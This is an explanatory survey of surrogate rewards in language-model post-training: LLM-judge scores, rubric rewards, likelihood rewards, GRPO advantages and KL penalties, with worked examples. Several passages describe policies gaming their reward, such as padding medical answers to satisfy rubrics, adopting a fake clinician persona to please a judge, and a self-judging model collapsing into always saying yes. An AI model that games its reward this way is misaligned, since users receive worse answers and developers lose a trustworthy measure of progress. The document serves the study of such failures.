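# Language-model judgments, likelihoods and pairwise preferences as stand-in rewards

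## Why a stand-in for utility is needed and how training uses it

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a huge body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This later training is called post-training, and much of it is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, some procedure assigns that answer a number, called the reward, and an update makes high-reward answers more likely. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on the procedure that assigns the reward.

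The reward for an arithmetic answer is easy to compute. If the question is 17 × 24, a few lines of code can compare the model's answer with 408. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form of such a reward: 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a woman writes that her father takes a blood thinner, has just hit his head on a cupboard door and feels fine. A useful reply tells her, in words a worried person can act on, to get him to a doctor today, because a bleed inside the skull can take hours to show. No program can check for that, since two good replies may share hardly a sentence and a dangerous one may differ from a good one by a single word about timing. Doctors can tell them apart. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations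 with scoring criteria that physicians wrote, and 262 physicians across 60 countries worked on it. But training needs far more judgments than a test does. The reinforcement-learning run in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, used a pool of about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each question it drew. A single pass through that pool would produce about 9 million answers to score.

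Medical advice is one of many tasks without ground-truth labels. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists summarising long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as other examples. The paper notes that where such labels exist, developers can simply train on them. Where they don't, developers need a substitute that a computer can calculate, and they optimise that.

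*True utility* is what the task is meant to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. In this example, it is the father getting the care he needs. The *surrogate reward* is the computable signal that training maximises instead. It may be a score from a language model, the probability that a model assigns to a reference answer, or a preference between two outputs. The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a distribution over outputs for each prompt. A *judge* is a language model whose verdict or score on an output is used as a reward or an evaluation. Papers often call true utility "true reward" or "gold reward", and the surrogate "proxy reward".

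Even the arithmetic checker is a surrogate if one wants more than the right number, because it gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses of checkable rewards. Arithmetic is unusual because the surrogate matches a large part of the true utility, and anyone can verify how much of it.

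### Selecting outputs and changing the model

The simplest way to optimise a reward is *best-of-n*, which means drawing n outputs for a prompt, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest surrogate reward. A service that writes sixteen replies to the woman and shows her the one the judge scores highest is optimising against that judge, even though the model's weights don't change. For this reason, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats selection among outputs as a separate route to reward hacking, alongside weight updates and revisions to stored prompts.

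How much optimisation is that? The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the optimised policy π and the policy it started as, π₀:

D(π ‖ π₀) = average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

The KL divergence between the new policy and the old one is zero if nothing has changed. If the new policy always writes one particular reply, and the old one wrote that reply once in a thousand tries, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for sixteen samples and 5.9 for a thousand. The paper's experiments went up to 60,000 samples per prompt, or about 10 nats, so best-of-n takes many samples and still stays close to the old policy.

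Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead, so it can travel much further. Its standard objective has two terms:

maximise: average surrogate reward − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the *KL penalty*, and β is the amount of reward needed to offset each nat of divergence. With β = 0.1, a change in behaviour that adds 2 nats must raise the reward by more than 0.2 to be worthwhile. The penalty is there because the reward is at best a proxy, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and because a learned reward is least reliable on outputs unlike those it was learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) takes the same precaution by capping the divergence at a fixed amount instead of penalizing it.

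The KL penalty is popular, but it is unclear whether it protects true utility. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the score from their "gold" model (a larger reward model that stood in for human raters) depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty only made the run settle sooner, much like early stopping. They warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, left the penalty out because they saw no gain from it, whereas *DeepSeekMath* sets its coefficient, β, to 0.04. A KL penalty in a training recipe is therefore weak evidence of safety by itself.

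Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

### One GRPO step on eight answers

Many of the recent experiments with judges use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO is based on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead uses the average reward of several answers sampled for the same prompt.

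Suppose the policy writes eight answers, the group size in Liu and colleagues' runs, and the judge accepts (1) or rejects (0) each. Every answer then gets an *advantage*, which says how hard the update will push its probability up or down:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the judge accepts one of the eight answers, the mean is 0.125. The accepted answer is 0.875 above the mean, and each of the other seven is 0.125 below it. The squared deviations add up to 0.875, and dividing by seven and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of about 0.354. The accepted answer gets 0.875 / 0.354 ≈ 2.47, and each rejected one gets about −0.35. If the judge accepts four, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.535. Each accepted answer then gets only about 0.94.

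| Accepted, of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

(These figures use the sample standard deviation. Dividing by eight in place of seven would give an accepted answer 2.65 when the judge accepts one and 1.00 when it accepts four. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, notes that the estimate depends on this convention. A small constant in the denominator takes care of the top and bottom rows, where the standard deviation is zero.)

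The update then raises the probability of every token, or word fragment, in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the rest. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when the answers were sampled; Liu and colleagues set the bounds at 0.8 and 1.3 times that value. Clipping restrains only a single update, whereas the KL penalty, where there is one, restrains the policy's total change from the starting policy. The policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

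Three features of this arithmetic matter a good deal once the reward comes from a judge that makes mistakes.

An accepted answer gets a large push when few others in its group are accepted. If all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, an exact checker rejects them all, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. A judge that wrongly accepts one of them gives that answer an advantage of 2.47, the largest possible in a group of eight. If a judge accepted 5% of wrong answers and its mistakes were independent, about a third of such groups (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34) would contain at least one false acceptance. Real mistakes cluster around particular kinds of answer, which is worse for training because the policy can move towards producing them.

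Judges often give grades instead of verdicts, and the formula also stretches small differences between grades because it uses only their relative position. Seven answers graded 7.0 and one graded 7.1 give the top answer the same 2.47 as seven rejections and one acceptance. If a judge slightly favours longer replies, and the eight replies are otherwise equal, the signal comes entirely from that preference.

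Training must also assign credit within an answer. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token gets the same advantage. If a reply opens with a reassuring phrase and then gives the correct advice, training reinforces both equally, regardless of which one led the judge to favor the reply.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Wang and colleagues list reward gaming, reward overoptimisation and specification gaming as terms that are close to reward hacking or synonymous with it. Two of these are worth keeping apart. *Reward hacking* names a cause: the surrogate reward rises through exploitation of its errors while true utility stalls or falls. *Overoptimisation* names the shape of a curve, on which true utility first rises with the surrogate reward and then falls as optimisation continues. (Some authors reserve the word for the falling half; Aouad and colleagues do.)

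Reward hacking and overoptimisation often occur together, but the evidence can show either one alone. A medical assistant's training might, from the first step, reinforce only the habit of opening with "In my experience as a clinician", because the judge scores such openings higher. This is reward hacking without a peak in true utility, which never rises. In another run, accuracy might climb for 300 steps and then fall. This is overoptimisation, and it can be seen on a plot well before anyone has worked out which error in the reward is responsible. Neither term applies in the milder case where the surrogate reward rises by thirty points and true utility by five, because the model does improve, even though the score overstates the gain.

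*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a pair of rewards hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, in that it never ranks a worse cleaning plan strictly above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic is not safe, because it ranks a clean attic (worth 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). In this example, omissions are safe as long as the omitted rooms together are never worth more than a room the reward still counts. It's hard to be confident that a reward for medical advice meets a similar condition.

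This definition establishes that hacking is possible, but not whether a given training run will lead to it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds two requirements for reward hacking. First, the surrogate must have been reasonable to begin with, since a reward unrelated to the task is just a bad choice. Second, there must be a threshold below which true utility counts as low. The starting policy's true utility is the natural choice, because a run that ends below it has made the policy worse.

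### From human comparisons to judges

The idea of learning a reward that nobody can write down is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the choices and trained an agent, either a simulated robot or an Atari player, to maximise the model's output. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons. They also saw early on that a learned reward could fail. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. They addressed this by collecting new comparisons during training.

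Language-model developers adopted the recipe, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced some of the human labelling. A model compared two replies to a harmful prompt against a short list of written principles, and its choices replaced human labels of harmlessness, though people still labelled helpfulness. Bai's team called this "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF. They trained a separate preference model on the labels and used its scores as the reward, whereas many later experiments use the judging model's verdict directly.

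Checkable rewards came next, and Lambert describes them as the newest of the three main kinds of post-training. Programs that compare final answers or run unit tests made long reinforcement-learning runs on mathematics and code practical. GRPO is now closely associated with these rewards, but *DeepSeekMath* originally ran it with a learned reward model. That run raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, which shows that an imperfect stand-in can improve performance on the task.

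Researchers are now trying to get the same kind of gain on tasks where no checker exists. Liu and colleagues observe that training with checkable rewards does not carry over easily to such tasks, so human or AI feedback remains the main way to train for them. Kenton and colleagues think that using judges as rewards could become a dominant method of post-training. They also point out a practical problem. If true utility peaks and then declines during training, a developer with an answer key can go back and keep the model from the peak. Without an answer key, the developer can see only the surrogate reward, which may still be rising while true utility falls.

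## Scores and rubrics from a language-model judge

A language-model judge produces text, but GRPO requires a numerical reward for every answer. The developer has to choose how to convert the text into a number, and that choice determines how much of the judge's assessment the policy can learn from.

### Turning a verdict into a number

The crudest method assigns a fixed number to each verdict a judge can give. *UQLM* (2025), a software package for estimating how far to trust a model's answers, converts "incorrect", "uncertain" and "correct" to 0, 0.5 and 1. A prompt can also ask the judge for a number directly. Liu and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 9, under rules about qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness. They added a rule against outputs written to get a high score, because policies in a preliminary experiment had learned to produce them.

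Whole numbers throw a lot away. Suppose a judge gives 7 to two replies to the woman whose father hit his head. GRPO then treats the replies as equal, even if the judge nearly gave one an 8 and the other a 5. The probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score show these near misses, and the *expected score* uses all of them:

expected score = sum, over possible scores x, of x · p(x)

Suppose that for reply A the judge assigns probability 0.12 to "6", 0.48 to "7", 0.20 to "8" and the remaining 0.20 to tokens that aren't scores. Dividing the three scores' probabilities by 0.80 makes them add up to 1 and gives 0.15, 0.60 and 0.25. The expected score is 6 × 0.15 + 7 × 0.60 + 8 × 0.25 = 7.1. For reply B, the rescaled probabilities are 0.25 for "5", 0.20 for "6" and 0.55 for "7", so the expected score is 6.3. The most likely score is 7 for both replies, but A's expected score is 0.8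 higher.

*TrustJudge* (2025) makes this argument in general terms, and tests on fixed sets of outputs support it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean of the distribution consistently beat the most likely score. The difference is small when the judge reasons step by step first, because most of the probability then usually falls on one score. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that using the probabilities usually helps, but the best range of scores varied across judges and datasets.

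*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a pilot that compared four forms of reward by training a policy with each. A teacher model made a two-way judgment of each output, and the reward was the teacher's probability, the logarithm of that probability, a logit difference or the verdict alone. On grade-school mathematics and coding problems, the log probability gave the largest average gain, 13.3 percentage points, and the verdict alone gave the smallest. Each form had only one training run, so the results are weak evidence for favoring any one of them.

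Finer scores have a drawback under GRPO, which magnifies small differences within a group. If every answer in a group gets the same whole-number score, the group produces no update. Expected scores almost never tie, so the same group would produce an update whether or not the differences reflect quality.

Many judges answer just Yes or No. Here too the probabilities contain more than the word. A language model first computes a raw number for each token, its *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit of Yes minus the logit of No, call it G, equals the logarithm of P(Yes)/P(No). The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns this margin into a number between 0 and 1:

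reward = σ(aG + b)

With a = 1 and b = 0, the reward is the judge's own probability of Yes, ignoring other tokens. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each criterion of a rubric this way. But a judge's probabilities can be badly overconfident, so *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) fits a and b to answers of known correctness, sampled before training. For example, at a margin of G = 2, the judge's probability is 0.88. If only 62% of answers with that margin are correct, a fit with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5 lowers the reward to 0.62.

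The fit (Platt scaling) needs few labelled answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used 1,024 in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* and report that about a hundred are enough. Their employer builds the judge they tested, but they also report where it failed. On problems that the policy mostly got wrong, the judge's average probability was 0.28, though only 17% of the answers were right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the fit becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from the outputs used to make it. The fit corrects the judge's confidence but can't change which of two answers scores higher, because the curve only rises (for positive a).

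If the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the probability of Yes depends on the reasoning it happened to write. A developer can ask the judge several times and use the share of Yes votes as the score. For a judge that says Yes 70% of the time, the share from five votes has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5) ≈ 0.20, and halving that error requires twenty votes.

Averaging more votes removes only some of the error. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise. Averaging reduces the noise but not the bias, such as a preference for long answers, which shifts every vote in the same direction. Using several different judges also has limited benefit, because they make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*,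 a survey of 58 studies, cite a finding that nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

### Judging with and without a reference answer

Wang gave the judges a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored this solution 0.82 and accepted it.

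A *reference-free judge* sees only the prompt and the output. It has to find mistakes by itself, so its knowledge and care limit what it can catch. It can notice that a reply ignores half the question, contradicts itself, or gets wrong a fact the judge knows. Mistakes are harder to catch when a stronger model wrote the output. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a reference-free judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models and only 17% from strong ones. The same judge rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

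A *reference-reading judge* would also have seen the number 41. It only has to decide whether two answers agree, so it can catch errors on problems it couldn't solve, but it depends on the reference being right. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular coding test, are wrong, and a judge that trusts them will reject correct programs. Open-ended questions add another problem because the reference is only one of many good answers. If the reference reply to the woman recommends seeing a doctor today, the judge may mark down a reply that recommends calling an emergency line, even though a doctor might be happy with either.

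### Rubric rewards

A reference can also reach the judge indirectly, through a *rubric*. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave two OpenAI models a question and its reference answer and asked for a list of criteria specific to that question. They did this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. Every criterion has a label that fixes its weight w: 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional and 0.9 if it concerns a pitfall to avoid. The judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and then:

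reward = sum of w · c / sum of w

One of their questions concerns a man weighing 65 kg whose blood is dangerously acidic. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? According to the reference, the formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents) for a full correction, but a prudent first dose is about 150, because a rapid overcorrection is risky. Here is how a reply might fare if it quotes the patient's values, calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it:

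| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | First half only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | No |
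| Mentions the danger of overcorrection | 0.9 | No |

The weights add up to 5.3. The reply scores 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 from a strict judge, which rejects the half-met criterion, and 2.4/5.3 = 0.45 from a lenient one, which accepts it. So advice to give five times the prudent dose can receive nearly half the available reward, because a weighted sum lets small merits offset a dangerous mistake.

There are other ways to combine criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also handed the judge the whole list and asked for one score from 1 to 10. This worked better than the weighted sum in their tests, although nobody can then see how the judge weighed the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that also allows negative weights:

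reward = [ sum of w · c over positive criteria + sum of |w| · (1 − c) over negative criteria ] / sum of |w|

A negative criterion pays out when the bad property is absent. One side effect is that a blank reply collects the entire negative share.

How much does a rubric add to a single overall score? Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. They changed only the reward:

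| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall score, no reference | 23.9% |
| One overall score, judge reads a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Rubrics written by a model that was given a reference did as well as rubrics written by people, which matters because physicians' time is expensive. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

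These numbers somewhat overstate the advantage of rubrics, because HealthBench also grades with rubrics and the same small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and the test. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent test because it has an answer key. On it, rubrics outperformed a single score by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

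Rubrics also help where answer keys exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes methods that use them to penalise bad reasoning steps that a check of the final answer would miss. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that the developers of two recent large models, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, use rubric-guided judges in training.

### Partial credit

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rubric reward, the share of checklist items that an answer meets. A model writes the checklist from the prompt alone. The judge can vote several times on each item, which counts as met if enough votes are yes. In one example, the prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel". An answer that meets two of these requests gets 2/3, while a pass-or-fail judge would give it 0. With such a judge, the policy would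 learn nothing if every answer in the group failed.

Training on such rewards raised scores by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check. The program was not used in training, so it was an independent measure of true utility.

Splitting a verdict into K items reduces noise, roughly in proportion to K if the judge's errors on different items are independent. But it also rewards answers that fail. Suppose a single overall verdict wrongly accepts 30% of failing answers, and a judge scoring three items gets each one right 90% of the time. Under a strict standard, an answer that misses any item deserves 0.

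- If the answer meets one item, the checklist gives it 0.37 on average. The mean squared error is 0.16, well below the single verdict's 0.30.
- If the answer meets two items, the checklist gives it 0.63 on average. The mean squared error is 0.43, so the single verdict is now closer to the strict standard.

A longer checklist wouldn't fix the near-miss case, because partial credit accounts for 0.40 of the 0.43. Whether that is an error may depend on the task. Someone who asked for three formatting changes and got two may well feel two-thirds satisfied, but two-thirds of a safe dosing plan could be worthless.

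### Training the judge

A general-purpose model can act as a judge if the prompt tells it to, but training brings it closer to a chosen standard. Liu and colleagues took gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as their *gold-standard judge*, and it scored about 164,000 examples. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to write the score immediately. Reasoning judges learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning as well as its score, and then went through reinforcement learning on the known scores. For a predicted score ŝ and a known score s, the reward was:

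reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81, or −1 if ŝ is not a valid score

Since the largest possible squared error is 81, a judge that misses by one point still earns 0.99, and one that misses by three earns 0.89. This stage mostly taught the judges to finish properly, reducing malformed judgments, such as those that repeated text endlessly, from 5–10% to less than 1%. The judging ability seems to have come from imitation, and the team concluded that access to the large model's reasoning was essential. Reasoning judges were only slightly closer to the gold standard than non-reasoning ones on fixed outputs, but the two kinds had very different effects on the policies they trained.

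A judge trained on known labels learns which verdict is right but gets little help in deciding what to look for. If the reward depends only on the verdict, every token of the judge's reasoning gets the same credit, whether it names a sensible criterion or an irrelevant one. People who compare outputs often write a sentence or two explaining their preference, and Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) use these notes to train judges in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*.

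Their method uses one model as both student and teacher. The student judges a pair of outputs without the annotator's note. The teacher is given the note and computes its own probabilities for each token of the student's reasoning. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In one example, the student gave a probability of 0.83 to judging a story on originality. The annotator had stressed details that a reader could verify, and the teacher shifted probability to words such as "correctness" and "fidelity". In the reasoning they analysed, the words that name and define criteria made up 16.7% of the text but 44.4% of the training signal.

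Hong's team also dropped the positions where the note led the teacher to put the most probability on a single word, because they suspected that these positions encouraged memorising. With models of 4 and 30 billion parameters, the resulting judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate on subjective tasks than judges trained on verdicts alone, and were competitive on objective tasks. Accuracy here means agreement with labelled preferences, and using a more accurate judge to train a policy may not produce a better policy.

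All of these methods finish training the judge before they start training the policy. Dash and colleagues also used one model as both policy and judge, with shared weights. The model raised its reward by becoming a more lenient judge, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. They call this failure "always-yes collapse", and they countered it by continuing to train the model on labelled judgments and by penalising a general drift towards Yes.

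### Judge error and specification error

A rubric for the woman's question might include the criterion that the reply tells her to get her father to a doctor today. If a reply says "it may be worth seeing a doctor at some point" and the judge marks the criterion as met, the judge has misapplied it, which is called *judge error*. Another reply might meet every criterion but add that aspirin is fine for the headache. Aspirin makes bleeding worse, but no criterion mentions it, so even a perfect judge would give the reply full marks. This is *specification error*, in which the criteria miss part of true utility, and a better judge does not reduce it.

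Researchers measure judge error by giving a stronger judge the same rubric and outputs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models as the stronger judge. On medical answers, gpt-4o-mini had a *false-positive rate* of 10.3% per criterion, compared with 4.8% for the larger gpt-oss-120b. Both judges accepted criteria with several parts when the answer met only some of them, credited claims that the answer never stated, and accepted text that was only roughly on topic.

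A comparison of this kind can't reveal specification error, because both judges use the same rubric. So Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel compare outputs without a rubric. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with gpt-oss-120b as judge. The panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness.

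The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content, so a policy can collect most of the reward by writing more. This explanation rests on correlations, and the panel's verdicts without a rubric reflect the models' own preferences, including any bias against long answers. But factual correctness also fell, and those preferences are less likely to explain that.

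Criteria that penalize bad content may be difficult to write well. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these "pitfall" criteria from their model-written rubrics, the trained policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect the criteria were too vague to matter, since writing a useful one requires predicting which mistakes the policy will make.

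## Likelihoods as rewards

A *likelihood reward* is based on the probability that a model assigns to a given text, usually a reference answer. If a dataset contains an answer to every prompt, a developer can use this reward instead of a judge. The training program measures how probable the policy's reasoning makes the answer in the dataset.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. It scores each attempt at a question in three steps:

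1. The policy writes out its reasoning and stops just before the final answer.
2. The program inserts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would have gone.
3. The policy computes the probability of each token of the reference, given the question, the reasoning and the reference's earlier tokens. The product of these probabilities is the reward.

In the earlier problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. If the reasoning ends with "5 + 8 + 28", the model might give the reference answer, 41, a probability of 0.9. If the reasoning leaves out the third child, 41 might get 0.02. The program uses these probabilities as the rewards, without having the policy generate an answer or a second model check it.

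When the reference answer is inserted, a tokenizer may merge the answer's first character with the character just before it, giving the model a sequence of tokens that it never produces itself. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the reasoning one character early, inside the tag that opens the answer.

### Why the probability equals expected accuracy

Suppose exactly one string counts as correct. Conventional training lets the policy write an answer y after its reasoning z and pays 1 if y matches the reference y\*, and 0 otherwise. For a question x, the average reward for that reasoning is:

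sum over all answers y of π(y | x, z) · (1 if y = y\*, otherwise 0) = π(y\* | x, z)

Every term in the sum is zero except the one for y\*, which leaves the probability of the reference answer. VeriFree therefore has the same objective as training with an exact-match checker, but it calculates the average reward instead of estimating it from a single answer.

This matters most on hard questions. If the reference answer has a probability of about 0.05 after each of eight attempts at reasoning, a checker will reject all eight answers about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and the policy will learn nothing from them. The likelihood reward still distinguishes reasoning that gives the reference a probability of 0.08 from reasoning that gives it 0.03. Zhou and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate never has higher variance than the estimate from the checker's rewards.

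VeriFree's gradient has two parts. One makes the policy more likely to write reasoning that leads to the reference answer. The other makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning, in proportion to the probability it already has. Suppose the reasoning leads to 7 apples and the reference answer is 6. The probability of 6 is then close to zero, so VeriFree hardly trains the model to write 6 after that reasoning.

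Zhou's team trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, VeriFree raised the smallest model's score from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a separate model as the verifier raised it to 47.0%, almost the same, but required keeping that second model in memory.

The proof applies only when a single string is correct. If the reference is 8/5, an answer of 1.6 earns no reward under exact match, and reasoning that shifts probability from 8/5 to 1.6 lowers the likelihood reward.

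### What the logarithm changes

Some methods use the logarithm of the reference's probability as the reward. Language models are trained to maximise the same quantity in pretraining, when they learn to predict text. For a given question, taking the logarithm preserves the ranking of different pieces of reasoning but changes the gaps between their scores. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the plain reward by 0.009 and the logarithm by 2.3, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 increases them by 0.01 and 0.02. The logarithm therefore puts far more weight on references to which the model assigns a low probability.

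Taking the logarithm also changes which policy is best overall. Suppose policy A gives the references to two questions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.001, and policy B gives them 0.4 and 0.4. A has the higher average probability (0.50 against 0.40) and answers more questions correctly. But B has a much higher average logarithm (−0.92 against −3.46), because the logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes and so favours hedging.

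The logarithm also changes the gradient, giving full weight to the part that trains the model to write the reference answer, however bad the reasoning is. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this encourages poor reasoning, since the model learns, for example, to write the reference answer 6 after reasoning that leads to 7.

Another variant, JEPO, averages the reference answer's probability over several attempts before taking the logarithm, so a single bad attempt lowers the result less. If one attempt gives the reference a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.008, the average is about 0.40, which is how often the policy would be right. Averaging the logarithms instead would correspond to a probability of only 0.08.

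### Combining the tokens

A reference with several tokens has several probabilities, and the developer has to combine them. Suppose they are 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.9, and the weak token then improves to 0.05:

| Method | Weak token at 0.01 | Weak token at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.007 | 0.036 |
| Geometric mean | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Logarithm of the product | −4.9 | −3.3 |

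One token makes the product grow fivefold, and that token may be improbable only because the reference uses an unusual synonym. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the arithmetic mean. A long reference is also more likely to contain such a token. *RLPR* reports that VeriFree deals with the problem by leaving out questions whose reference answers exceed seven tokens, and that this excludes a lot of useful data.

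When they replaced the arithmetic mean with the likelihood of the whole sequence, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva, a mathematics test. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored higher on both, at 41.4% and 37.6%.

But the arithmetic mean can also hide an important error. Suppose the reference reply about the father who hit his head begins "He should not wait", with one token per word, but the policy's reasoning ends with the conclusion that he can rest at home. The likely word after "He should" is then "rest", and "not" gets a probability of only 0.01. After "not", "wait" is easy to predict and gets 0.9. If "He" and "should" also get 0.9 each, the mean is 0.68, even though the reasoning supports the opposite advice.

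Reasoning that reaches the right conclusion would still score higher, at about 0.9. But in a 100-token reference, raising the probability of "not" from 0.01 to 0.9 would add less than 0.01 to the mean, and differences in how well the model predicts the other 99 tokens could easily outweigh that.

RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference gets with no reasoning, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. The subtracted score is the same for every attempt at a question, so by itself it cancels out when GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average. Any effect on GRPO must therefore come from the clipping, which gives zero to reasoning that makes the reference less likely than it is with no reasoning. Removing this step lowered the score by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva. RLPR skips questions on which all the attempts score about the same, too, and removing that filter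 lowered the scores by 2.9 and 1.4 points.

### How well the reward separates right answers from wrong ones

Yu and colleagues asked people to mark sampled answers as right or wrong, then checked whether each reward ranked the right answers higher. They measured this with AUC (area under the curve), the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, with ties counting as half. AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

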